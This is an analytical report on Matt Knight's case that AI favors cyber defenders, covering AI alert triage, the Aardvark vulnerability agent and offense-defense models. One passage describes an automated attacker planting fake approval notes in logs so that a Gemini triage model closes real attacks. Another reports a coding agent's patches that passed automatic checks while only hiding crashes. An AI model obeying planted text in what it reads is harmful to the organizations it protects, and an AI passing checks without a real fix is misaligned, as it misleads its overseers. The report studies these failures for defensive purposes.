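# Matt Knight's argument that AI can shift the balance toward cyber defenders

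## 2020 to 2024: from failed experiments to AI that could sort security logs

Matt Knight, who ran security at OpenAI from 2020, argues that large language models (AI systems trained on text and code that can read, write and reason in both) help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. He reasons that security teams never have enough skilled staff, while a model can read more logs and code than any staff could, and can both find flaws and write the fixes.

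Knight is an electrical engineer by training, with a degree from Dartmouth, according to his speaker page, Black Hat's *Matthew Knight* (2024). He told the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast, OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2024), that he came to security by accident. In his first job he wrote software for wireless devices and needed a spectrum analyzer, an expensive instrument that shows which radio signals are present. He built one from cheap hardware and GNU Radio, a free signal-processing toolkit. He then noticed that the same kit could record and retransmit a signal, and that many devices accepted the copy as genuine. By 2016 he was at a company called Bastille Networks, reverse-engineering LoRa, a proprietary long-range radio protocol for small battery-powered devices. *Decoding LoRa* (Knight and Seeber, 2016) describes how he sent known messages through a commercial LoRa module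 and worked out the encoding from its output signals. He needed to do this because several of the algorithms in the manufacturer's documents differed from those in the chips. He also co-founded Agitator, a small security research company.

Knight joined OpenAI in June 2020, just as it was opening its GPT-3 model to outside developers, and led its security work for about five years. Heise online's *From Palantir to OpenAI* reported that he stayed head of security when Dane Stuckey arrived from Palantir as chief information security officer. In 2025 Knight became vice president for security products, the title given in Fordham University's *Fireside Chat*, and led the work on Aardvark, an AI agent that finds and fixes flaws in code. An agent is a language model that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as a code editor. Knight announced his resignation on January 26, 2026. He wrote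 in a farewell note, reported by Storyboard18 (2026), that the timing felt right because Aardvark had launched.

### An ordinary day in a security team

A company's computers log nearly everything that happens on them, including logins, web requests and the commands that engineers type. Monitoring software checks each log entry against a set of rules and raises an alert when one matches. A security analyst then reviews the alerts, most of which have harmless explanations. A 3 a.m. login from Lisbon might be a sales manager on a trip, and a burst of failed passwords might come from a script that somebody forgot to update. In this first sorting, called triage, the analyst either closes each alert or passes it to a more experienced colleague.

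*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security operations center (SOC) of a large organization can receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, almost none of which turn out to be real break-ins. An analyst who passes on a false alarm wastes a colleague's time, but closing an alert about a real attack is worse, because nobody may ever look at it again and the attack continues.

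In the afternoon a notice arrives about a vulnerability in the company's mail server, a flaw that an attacker could use. Its CVE number identifies it in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. The vendor has released a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, and an engineer spends the rest of the day finding out which machines still need it. Meanwhile somebody online has posted an exploit, working code that uses the flaw to get in. The team can do least about a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed.

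### GPT-3 fails, GPT-4 surprises

Knight arrived at OpenAI hoping to automate much of this work with GPT-3. In a December 2025 interview with the venture capital firm a16z, *The AI That Found A Bug In The World’s Most Audited Code*, he said he had managed to automate nothing with it. The model could take in only a short stretch of text at a time, and logs are long. It processed text as tokens, fragments of a few characters each, and its token vocabulary suited his team's data poorly. It also had too little knowledge of the world. GPT-3 could sometimes give plausible answers to trivia or multiple-choice questions, he recalled, but when the team asked it to classify log lines or find a bug in a piece of code, it failed or made something up.

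Some of these problems persisted after GPT-3. At the 2024 RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting, Knight still warned that a model asked for a list of CVEs may include some that do not exist, and that recordings of raw network traffic break up badly into tokens. Pluralsight's *How OpenAI is using their own AI in house for cybersecurity* (2024) reported the talk.

Knight's view of the technology changed in the summer of 2022, while OpenAI was training GPT-4. The security team got a snapshot of the model from about halfway through training and tried two things with it. He says they did this mostly late at night and for fun.

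The first was triage. The team took logs of the commands people type on a server, which Knight considers almost inhumane to make a person read. They instructed GPT-4 to act as an expert security analyst, summarize the behavior and decide whether a human should look further. When the log showed somebody setting up a web server, GPT-4 classified it as harmless, recommended no escalation and added a few tips for making the setup safer. The team then made the same logs gradually more suspicious by adding commands that accessed secrets and, at the extreme, a reverse shell, which is a connection that a machine opens outward to give an outsider control of its command line. GPT-4 now recommended that a person review them. Knight said neither GPT-3 nor GPT-3.5 could do this.

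So a general-purpose model, with one paragraph of instruction, could tell an obvious intrusion from routine work. It is unclear how well it could do so, because Knight gave no number of sessions or error rate and described no comparison with an analyst or a simple rule working on the same logs. The team had made the suspicious examples itself, and a reverse shell is one of the most obvious kinds of intrusion. The most useful missing figure is the rate of false alarms. At a company with 10,000 such sessions a day, a model that flagged one harmless session in twenty would produce about 500 false alarms daily.

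For the second test, the team used about 60,000 leaked internal chat messages from a cybercriminal group that had fallen apart earlier that year. The messages were in Russian and full of the clipped slang of the group's young members. The team fed them to GPT-4 in pieces and asked who the members were, whom they attacked, and what signs a defender should look for. According to the answers, the group mainly attacked soft civilian targets, including transportation companies, and was getting in through a security appliance, perhaps using a zero-day. The messages also showed that many victims were finding the intruders and removing them, since the criminals complained to each other about losing access.

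Knight argued that the same job would otherwise have required linguists and technical experts working together for an unknown length of time. That seems fair, and a mistake here does less harm than one in triage, because an analyst can check an answer against the messages behind it. But he reported no such check, and no human analysis of the same messages for comparison. "Soft civilian targets" is also a general answer, which a model could reach while misreading much of the slang. Knight told both stories three years later, as a senior employee of the company that made the model, when his job was to build security products on its successors. They are weak evidence of how reliable GPT-4 was, though they are good evidence of what changed his mind.

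### The argument from scarcity

The team then put some modest tools to use. In the 2024 talk, as Pluralsight reported it, Knight described a classifier that sends employees' questions to the right security engineer, a tool that turns a chat between two engineers into the first draft of an incident report, and a filter for the bug reports, many of them spam, that outsiders send in hope of a reward. Errors in most of these tools do little harm, since a misrouted question still reaches an engineer and engineers correct the draft report. The filter carries more risk because a real bug that it marks as out of scope could go unread for a long time. Knight stressed that the filter did no real security analysis and only sorted reports against the program's rules.

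Knight's favorite example, which he called trivial, is a chatbot that questions employees. When monitoring software finds that someone in marketing has changed a setting in an unsafe way, a highly paid security engineer ordinarily has to message that person, introduce themselves, ask whether the change was deliberate, wait, and ask again, while doing the same for every other open case. OpenAI's bot sends the first message on Slack, the workplace chat service, and collects the reply. The engineer already has the explanation when they open the case, and then decides what to do. The tl;dr sec newsletter issue *OpenAI's Security Bots, Slack's IMDSv1 ➡️ 2 Journey, the Kubenomicon* noted that OpenAI later released its security team's Slack bots as open-source software.

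In the OpenSSF interview of June 2024, Knight gave the general reasoning behind such tools, as a thesis he was still refining. He said AI can help security practitioners "where they're constrained", and he named three constraints. These were capability (whether a team has the expertise to find and fix a problem), speed (whether it can do so before the problem causes damage) and scale (there are always more code and logs than anyone has time to read).

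Knight's argument only requires a model to do passable work that nobody is doing now, or that keeps an expert from something harder. The model doesn't have to be better than the expert. The chatbot, for example, is no better at talking to the marketing department than an engineer would be, but it frees the engineer for other work. This reasoning is weaker where passable work can do harm, and Knight allowed for that, calling the tools very imperfect on their own. He also said in that interview that language models had so far underperformed at finding and fixing vulnerabilities in source code. Attackers run short of skill and time too, so they might gain as much from AI, a question Knight discussed at more length later.

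### The Cybersecurity Grant Program

In 2023 OpenAI launched a $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program, offering grants in increments of $10,000 as cash, credits for using its models, or the equivalent. Knight promoted the program in interviews, though the launch statement was a corporate document. The program had three aims: to get the newest AI capabilities to defenders "first and most", to develop ways to measure models' cybersecurity abilities, and to raise the level of public discussion. Suggested projects included automating triage and vulnerability patching, and moving old code into safer programming languages. OpenAI excluded offensive-security projects and preferred work that others could freely use.

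A year later, OpenAI had received more than 600 applications, and its *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) described eight of the funded projects. Some fit Knight's argument closely. A Boston University group was working on models that detect and fix vulnerabilities in code, the firm Coguard was using AI to find misconfigured software, and researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz were designing agents that respond to network intruders on their own. Three of the eight aimed instead to protect AI systems themselves. A Berkeley laboratory worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text that a model reads), the firm Mithril Security worked on keeping data private from the AI provider, and a Dartmouth laboratory worked on stopping attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. An MIT group studied how to automate red-teaming,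 the practice of attacking a system to test it, which is rather close to the work the rules excluded.

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects by March 2025. It also announces small grants of model credits for quick prototypes. Neither update includes how much each project received or measures whether the projects helped any defenders.

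### Does AI help analysts or replace them?

In the a16z interview, the host, Joel de la Garza, asked whether AI was close to taking over the work of first-level analysts. Knight saw no prospect of that. He said the field has far too few people and needs as many newcomers as it can get, with the best tools for them. De la Garza put the shortage at 3.5 million unfilled jobs in the United States, but added that the number was surely inflated. Neither man offered a firmer count, so the only evidence for the shortage here is their own experience of trying to hire.

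Even a solid count would leave the question open, because experienced engineers can be scarce while the need for beginners shrinks. Triage is largely beginners' work. Bono (2025) says in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* that junior analysts spend more of their day than senior ones on the suspicious emails that employees report. Knight hopes AI will also make the field easier to enter, because it is good at explaining hard subjects to learners. The recent studies of AI triage measured what happens to the work, which also bears on his claim, but they did not measure hiring.

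Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product that sorts reported phishing emails. He randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails to judge. One group worked without AI. The second received emails that the AI had sorted, with the likely malicious ones first, but did not know about the sorting. The third received the sorted emails and also saw the AI's verdicts and reasons. That group found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the analysts without AI. This figure assumes that the AI makes no mistakes, as it made none on the original emails, and that analysts never look at the emails it has cleared. With a less accurate AI and a higher share of malicious emails, the gain was about threefold.

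Most of it came from emails that people no longer had to read. The product closes those emails by itself, so "augment" is too mild a word for what it does with them.

Bono also planted mistakes in the AI's verdicts. When the AI had wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. He concludes that there is little point in having people recheck what the AI clears. The numbers could also support rechecking, since analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of these emails, and under the product's normal setting nobody would have caught any. The result also matters for Knight's standard safeguard, a final human review, because the reviewer is much more likely to miss a malicious email after the AI has called it safe.

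How often AI dismisses a real attack varies widely with the test. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted one set of 100 alerts with 98% accuracy, but the model received each alert together with the relevant recording of network traffic. Tsegai and colleagues made the model search for its evidence, as an analyst has to. They replayed four days of a company network's records, which included a staged attack, and took 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack. They tried five common ways of organizing an AI investigation, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Every one of them dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70%.

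The agents' most common mistake was tending to treat a search that returned no records as a sign of innocence, when the query itself may have been bad. Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one set-up, the review corrected 25 decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong. The researchers then built a system in which one agent investigates, another challenges its conclusion, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same underlying model, that system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, barely more than the true share of attacks. The improvement is impressive, but it comes from a single scenario in which nearly all the attack alerts were caused by somebody scanning a web server.

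Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, came to a similar view after simulating a very large company's network. Language models, including Google's Gemini 4, removed about 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected. Canale then fixed in advance which alerts the model could close, sent the riskiest straight to a person, and gave the model cleaner alerts. In three simulated runs, 25 of 127 detected attacks still depended on Gemini 4, and it dismissed none of them, but it dismissed four in three fresh runs. Attackers can also write part of what the model reads. In a separate test of a smaller Gemini model without those limits, an automated attacker planted cover stories in the logs, such as a note that the operations team had approved an urgent fix. Within eight tries, it got the model to close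 56% of the attacks that the model had at first kept open. Knight's team had tested GPT-4 on this kind of text, the commands that an intruder types, but with no intruder trying to fool it.

Security staff make much the same distinction. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 security-operations staff at 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for reports and for summarizing threat news, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analyzing attacks. OpenAI later also advised companies to start with reviews of past alerts, while people keep the authority to decide, and to move to live triage afterwards, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Cyber Defenders Need to Move at ‘Turbo Speed’*. The interviewed staff used to worry mainly about false alarms. They now worry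 that colleagues will miss attacks by trusting the models, but they still want to adopt them, partly because they feel that competition leaves them little choice.

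## 2025: Aardvark, an AI agent that finds and fixes flaws in code

The bots and filters that Knight's team built around GPT-4 saved time on work people were already doing. Knight told a16z in December 2025 that he had first thought of AI in security as this kind of efficiency tool. He said newer models, especially reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had since let his team do things that were "previously impossible", such as using Aardvark to search for zero-days.

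People have always found zero-days by reading code, so "impossible" is a strong word. But no company could afford to have an expert read every change to every program on the day a programmer made it, and a small company could not hire such an expert at all. Knight is therefore applying his earlier argument about scarcity to a much rarer skill than sorting alerts.

The project began about a year before the interview, when Knight teamed up with Dave Aitel, a veteran security researcher who was already experimenting with language models. They first scanned OpenAI's code, then some open-source projects. In October 2025, OpenAI opened a private beta of Aardvark, which ran on GPT-5.

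### How Aardvark works

Before language models, researchers mostly found new flaws by reading source code, taking finished programs apart, or running fuzzers, which feed a program enormous numbers of partly random inputs until it crashes. A fuzzer may produce hundreds of thousands of crashes, as Knight pointed out, and a person then has to trace them to their causes. Fuzzers also struggle with programs that check their input. If a program accepts only correctly formatted PDFs, it rejects nearly every random input at once, and flaws deeper in the code go undetected. Someone who reads the code can see what the check requires and write a file that passes.

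Aardvark works more like the reader. It studies the code, forms a suspicion, and writes and runs tests. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the launch announcement, stated that it does not rely on fuzzing, or on comparing a program's components with lists of known flaws. Suppose a web shop connects its code to Aardvark, and a programmer then adds a button for downloading invoices but forgets to check whose invoice it is. The work goes in this order:

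1. Aardvark reads the whole repository (the project's code and its history) and writes a threat model, a description of what the software does, what it must protect and where outsiders can reach it. For the shop, one rule would be that customers must not see each other's invoices.
2. It scans the project's history for existing flaws, and after that it examines each new commit, or saved change, against the repository and the threat model. The download button looks harmless by itself and is a flaw only because of the rule about invoices.
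3. It runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and tries to trigger the flaw. Here it might log in as one invented customer and request another's invoice.
4. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes a patch, and Aardvark scans the patch for new problems.
5. A person receives the explanation and the patch together, and can accept the patch with one click.

The sandbox test matters because faulty changes are rare. OpenAI estimated that about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs, or 12 in every 1,000. A scanner that caught 11 of those 12 but also wrongly flagged 5% of the sound commits would produce about 49 false alarms, so about four out of five warnings would be wrong. If testing removed nine-tenths of the false alarms and kept the real flaws, most of the remaining warnings would be right. However, the test cannot confirm flaws that appear only under conditions the sandbox does not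 reproduce.

The patch matters even more to Knight's argument. A list of flaws takes expert time that he says defenders lack, because somebody has to understand and fix each one. The list is also just as useful to an attacker. Attaching a patch helps the defender without helping an attacker break in, although the patch protects only the users who install it.

### What Aardvark found

OpenAI reported that Aardvark identified 92% of the known and artificially introduced vulnerabilities in a set of "golden" repositories. TechRadar's *OpenAI wants your next security researcher to be a bot* described these as code bases with well-documented flaws that serve as tests. OpenAI did not say how many flaws there were or what counted as finding one. Pointing to the right file is much easier than explaining the cause and triggering the flaw. The company also gave no false-alarm rate, which matters because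 a scanner that flagged every line would find 100% of the flaws. Since some of the flaws were already known, the model may also have read about them in training.

The flaws that Aardvark found in real software are better evidence. At launch, OpenAI counted 10 with CVE numbers. In March 2026, it counted 14 and said that someone else had also reported two. The accompanying list has 16 CVE numbers. The Hacker News (2026) matched seven of them to Thorium, a platform for analyzing suspicious files. The others include flaws in GnuTLS, which encrypts internet connections, and a way to bypass two-factor login in GOGS, which hosts code.

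OpenAI presented the list as examples of high-impact vulnerabilities. But in its private reports to the GnuTLS team, *[Security] Vulnerability in GnuTLS SCT extension parsing* and *[Security] Vulnerability in GnuTLS otherName SAN export*, it wrote that each flaw "may pose a medium risk". The list ranges from overflows in encryption software to a division by zero that crashes a service, so the number of CVEs is a poor measure of how much danger Aardvark removed.

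Knight's best-known example is a flaw in OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to most of the world's servers. He told a16z that Aardvark had found a memory-corruption bug there, which could make the program overwrite parts of memory it should leave alone, and that the flaw had received a CVE number and a patch. But OpenAI's list includes no CVE number for OpenSSH. OpenSSH's release notes from October 2025 and April 2026 credit nothing to OpenAI and include no memory corruption among their security fixes. OpenSSH's security page has no matching entry, though its latest entry dates from April 2025. The maintainers may have fixed the flaw in another release, or as an ordinary bug. Neither Knight nor OpenAI gave an identifier or a severity rating, so it is unclear how serious the flaw was.

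OpenSSH's page describes a 2024 flaw that could have let outsiders take complete control of many servers, and a 2023 memory fault that the maintainers believed nobody could exploit. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude found another memory flaw in OpenSSH and rated it critical. Human reviewers at the security firm Calif rated it low, according to Anthropic's public record of the flaw, *ANT-2026-T6EKK5DB* (2026).

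Evidence beyond OpenSSH also supports the broader claim that AI can find new flaws in heavily audited code. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan described finding a zero-day in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3 model and no special tooling. In late summer 2025, the security company Aisle used its own AI system to look for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Aisle reported in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* that the system found three of the four flaws with 2025 CVE numbers that OpenSSL announced that autumn, including one that had been there since 2009.

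Knight was also encouraged by OpenAI's own programmers. As head of security, he was used to developers who wanted fewer security findings, but these asked for more and wanted their new hires to use Aardvark too. He thought they liked how it explained a bug in terms of their own code, whereas an ordinary ticket gives only a CVE number and they have to work out what to do. He gave no figures for how many findings the programmers accepted or rejected, and they worked for the company that was building the tool.

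### The AI Cyber Challenge

Meanwhile, a public competition had tested the same idea and left much fuller records. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI donated $350,000 in model credits but did not compete. Seven finalist teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues analyzed the results in *SoK* (2026). The organizers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects, writing most of them from scratch so the models could not have seen them in training. A system got credit for finding a flaw only if it supplied an input that made the program misbehave.

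DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported that the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. A year earlier, the semifinalists had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched.

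DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but a task could be as small as judging whether somebody else's warning was correct. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending on computing and models as $359,000, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws. One system working alone would cost less, because the seven teams often found the same flaw, but the figure leaves out two years of the engineers' work.

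To see what the AI had added, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. The teams found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, many of them behind input checks that block random input. Zhang and colleagues credit this mainly to the language models. The result is good evidence for Knight's view that models can find flaws that older automatic tools cannot, but weaker evidence for leaving fuzzing out of Aardvark, since every finalist ran fuzzers alongside its models.

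There is less evidence about false alarms, because a reported flaw earned no points without an input that triggered it. But the organizers also gave the systems 13 warnings to judge, five of which were false. Two teams answered all 13, and one got nine right and the other ten.

Patching went worse. The share of correct patches ranged from 23% to 100% across teams, and the winner, Team Atlanta, reached 84%. Zhang and colleagues also gave a general coding agent, Claude Code, proof of each planted flaw and asked it for patches. For 53 flaws, its patches passed every automatic check: the program still built, the known attack no longer worked, and the functional tests succeeded. Human reviewers rejected the patches for 20 of those flaws. Some of these patches merely hid the crash; for instance, when a program could loop endlessly, the agent would cap the number of repetitions without fixing the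 cause.

The agent used a model from February 2025, and later models write much better code. But Aardvark's automatic rescan is also a check by software, and OpenAI has not published how many of Aardvark's patches are correct. The last safeguard is a person who sees a finished fix and a button to accept it. Bono's phishing trial suggests that people catch fewer errors after seeing an AI's verdict.

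### Open-source maintainers and XZ Utils

Knight has a personal reason to care about open-source software, since free tools such as GNU Radio gave him his start in security. Volunteers maintain many of the components that commercial software depends on, often working alone on many projects at once. Knight asked a16z's listeners what chance these volunteers have against a foreign intelligence service, citing the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression tools.

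Knight said that a solo developer was tricked into accepting help from someone using a false identity. Just before a major release, the helper added a backdoor, a secret way in. It reached a pre-release version of systemd, a component of Debian and other versions of Linux, where somebody caught it. If it had spread further, he said, it might have exposed half the internet.

Most of that matches the technical record, which began with a public email from the engineer Andres Freund on March 29, 2024. The part about systemd is slightly wrong. The backdoor was in XZ's own releases, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, not in systemd. Debian and some other Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to load a systemd library, which in turn loaded XZ's. This brought the backdoor into the OpenSSH server, where it let anyone with a particular secret key run commands. The infected versions had reached only test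 editions of the main distributions when Freund noticed that his logins took about half a second longer than usual.

Aardvark might not have caught the attack if it read only the public repository. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had hidden the malicious program inside files that looked like damaged compressed data for testing. The script that started unpacking them was in the release archives that distributions download, but not in the repository, so a tool that read only the repository would have found some unreadable test files and no code that used them. It might have flagged that no test used them either. It would have had a better chance of catching another of Jia Tan's commits, in which a stray period in a build file silently disabled a security feature.

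The larger problem is that a project's scanner reports to its maintainers, and Jia Tan, as one of them, could have dismissed the warning. In 2023 Jia Tan got a feature turned off in the tests of XZ run by Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, and the backdoor later used that feature. A scan by somebody outside the project, such as Debian's packagers, would have been harder to get around, especially if it covered the release archives.

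The AI Cyber Challenge offers a little evidence about backdoors. The finalists found planted backdoors that the fuzzer had missed in two projects, curl and Apache Commons Compress, but these were in readable source code and marked with a "flag" string. Nobody produced a correct patch for a disguised backdoor in Apache POI. The XZ case is thus strong evidence for Knight's premise that volunteers are badly outmatched, but much weaker evidence for his remedy, because Aardvark is designed mainly to catch honest mistakes.

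### Too many bug reports

Volunteers also have to read the reports that AI tools send them, and a plausible but false one can take a lone maintainer an evening to check. Maintainers told OpenAI that they already had plenty of vulnerability reports and that too many were of low quality. The curl project, whose data transfer tool runs on billions of devices, canceled its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched reports.

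In response, OpenAI promised to send maintainers only findings it had high confidence in, and dropped the fixed deadlines after which researchers often publish a flaw whether or not a patch is ready. Without a deadline, a flaw may go unpatched for longer, and someone else may find it in the meantime. OpenAI also launched Codex for OSS, a program that gives open-source maintainers free accounts, code review and vulnerability scanning.

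That risk is real. OODA Loop's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities* lists CVE-2025-15467 among the twelve flaws Aisle found, and the same CVE is on OpenAI's list. OpenSSH's release notes of August 2026 describe several security bugs that an AI tool found and a different researcher then found independently. The maintainers concluded that attackers can probably find these bugs too, and decided to release fixes more often.

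They also reported receiving a large number of AI-assisted reports, many with no security impact under realistic conditions. They still welcome such reports, particularly when a person has checked the finding and attached a test and a proposed fix. This is close to what Knight wanted Aardvark to deliver. Someone other than the maintainer then has to do the checking, and a wrong patch that passes the tests is harder to spot than a silly bug report.

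Some projects can handle many findings. Willison (2026) reproduced a chart showing that the Firefox browser received 17 to 31 security fixes a month through January 2026 and 423 in April. But Firefox has paid staff, unlike most of the projects Knight worries about.

### Relaunch as Codex Security

On March 6, 2026, some weeks after Knight's resignation, OpenAI relaunched Aardvark as Codex Security and offered it to paying ChatGPT customers as a research preview. The basic steps stayed the same, but users can now edit the threat model. When they change the severity of a finding, the tool uses the correction in later scans.

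OpenAI reported that the tool had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in the beta testers' repositories over the previous 30 days. The scans produced 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones, together about one for every 106 commits. OpenAI argued that the small share of critical findings showed how little noise the tool made, but a rare warning can still be wrong. The company also said that false positives had fallen by more than half during the beta, and findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90%. It gave no starting level for either, so readers can't tell how common these errors still were.

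Public credits give a much smaller but more reliable count. CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits*, a database run by Luxembourg's computer emergency center, listed 59 security advisories under "OpenAI Codex Security" by August 2026, with a researcher's handle beside the name. Findings in companies' private code rarely lead to public advisories, so the number of confirmed flaws is probably higher. OpenAI has not said how many of the 11,353 serious findings from the beta were real, or how many the code's owners fixed.

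## 2024 to January 2026: whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers can also use AI to look for flaws, and they don't have to write a patch or get anyone to install it. Security researchers use the term "offense-defense balance" for the question of whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Knight had discussed this question publicly since at least May 2024, when he joined the security chiefs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a podcast panel, *Securing the Black Box* (de la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024).

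He gave his fullest answer in the a16z interview of December 2025. De la Garza put the usual worry to him. An attacker has unlimited shots on goal and needs only one to go in, so an AI that can keep trying forever seems ideal for attacking. Knight made four claims in reply:

1. Defenders can run as many automated attempts as attackers. When de la Garza described the attackers' endless shots, Knight answered, "So do we."
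2. Defense need not be perfect. Knight called it "debatable" that defenders must be right every time, because an intruder who gets some access can still get "booted out".
3. State hackers had experimented with AI and mostly had little success. Knight took this from OpenAI's first report on the misuse of its models.
4. Most of the value so far goes to defenders. He presented this as his own opinion and thought most security chiefs would share it.

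### Searching for the same flaws

"So do we" is true for anyone who has the source code and can pay for the scans. The attacker can still be better off when both sides make the same number of attempts, because they may find different flaws. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) works out how this advantage changes as both sides search harder.

In their model, a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N flaws that still work. If both sides find the same number, x, this is x(1 − x/N). In a program with 50 flaws, the attacker can expect 4.5 working flaws when each side finds 5, a maximum of 12.5 when each finds 25, and 4.5 again when each finds 45.

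Better tools help attackers while both sides are finding few flaws, and help defenders once both are finding most of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated flaw-hunting was unclear, but expected it to favor defenders decisively if the tools ever found large majorities of flaws faster than programmers added new ones. Knight's optimism requires defenders to be past, or close to, the point where better tools start to help them more than attackers. Aardvark's 92% detection rate would put them well past it, but that rate comes only from OpenAI's test repositories, and most software isn't checked by Aardvark.

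Much also depends on whether attackers' and defenders' tools find the same openings. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, compared two cases. If each side finds openings at random, a defender who has closed a million can still lose to a far weaker attacker who has found a thousand, because the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. If a stronger AI finds everything a weaker one does and more, the attacker needs an AI at least as good as the defender's. Aisle and OpenAI both listed the same OpenSSL flaw among their finds, which suggests some overlap. Overlap helps defenders who scan before attackers do, but it makes scanning late more dangerous.

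The formula also assumes that defenders close every flaw they find. If each fix reaches the attacker's target only half the time, the expected number of working flaws becomes x(1 − x/2N). This number rises until both sides have found every flaw, so better tools never reduce it. With 50 flaws, the attacker ends up with 25 that work.

An invented example shows the same problem in terms of an attacker's chance of finding a way in. A system has 50 independent flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. The chance of missing all 50 is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%, so the attacker almost certainly finds at least one. If defenders scan first and have a 92% chance of removing each flaw, the attacker can use a flaw only if it survives the scan (8%) and the attacker then finds it (10%). The chance is then 0.8% for each flaw, and about 33% for finding at least one.

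| Invented case | Chance that the attacker finds at least one working flaw |
|---|---|
| No scan; attacker finds each flaw with 10% probability | 99% |
| Defenders first remove each flaw with 92% probability | 33% |
| Same scan, but the attacker's probability rises to 50% | 87% |
| Same scan, attacker at 10%, but users install only half of the fixes | 94% |

Defenders who scan first cut the risk by two-thirds if the attacker does not improve. A better-equipped attacker undoes most of that gain, and slow patching undoes nearly all of it even if the attacker does not improve.

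Companies have sound reasons for patching slowly. Updates often require a restart, and a faulty one can disrupt systems as an attack would, as when a 2024 update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded flights. Attackers can tolerate unreliable tools much more easily. Lohn therefore wants governments to fund live patching, which changes software without stopping it, and software that its makers can mathematically prove secure. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about the organizations likely to lag furthest behind, those with old software and few security staff.

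In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) argued that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch after a flaw becomes public. They pointed to researchers who had quickly recreated hundreds of known vulnerabilities from public information. As one possible remedy, they imagined companies using AI to find and patch flaws in the software they buy, without waiting for the vendor. This would speed up Knight's remedy, but they acknowledged that it raises questions about whether the patches are correct and who is liable if they aren't.

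*Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepted that AI had traditionally helped defenders but warned that several changes could favor attackers, including the rising cost of running the most capable models. A defender has to pay to scan everything it runs, while an attacker can spend its whole budget on one promising program.

### Getting intruders out again

Knight is more convincing when he says that defense need not be perfect. An intruder who controls one laptop still has to find the valuable data, gain access to it, and copy it out without setting off an alarm. In leaked chats that Knight's team analyzed with GPT-4, criminals complained that victims had noticed them and thrown them out.

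Lohn gives several reasons why AI could help with this. An attacker who wants to stay inside a network has to succeed again each time defenders remove them. Defenders can also connect powerful computers to their own network and scan a gigabyte of software for flaws. An intruder who tried to run the same scan on the victim's machines, or to send a gigabyte elsewhere for scanning, would risk discovery. Defenders also set the network's rules, so they can slow down suspicious connections or require a person's approval before anyone encrypts important files.

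In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a policy brief for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Lohn (2025) concluded that such delays could let defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. He said this would require AI to do the defensive work reliably and defenders to keep pace with the discovery of new flaws and attack methods. He called that advantage "far from guaranteed".

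However, throwing an intruder out does not bring back stolen data. Some flaws also give attackers what they want in one step. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, let outsiders read other users' private information straight from a website's server. Even a team that throws out 99 of every 100 intruders in time has a 63% chance of failing at least once over a hundred independent break-ins. The team also has to notice the intruders, which the ordinary AI investigators in Tsegai and colleagues' tests often failed to do.

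### State hackers in 2024 and 2025

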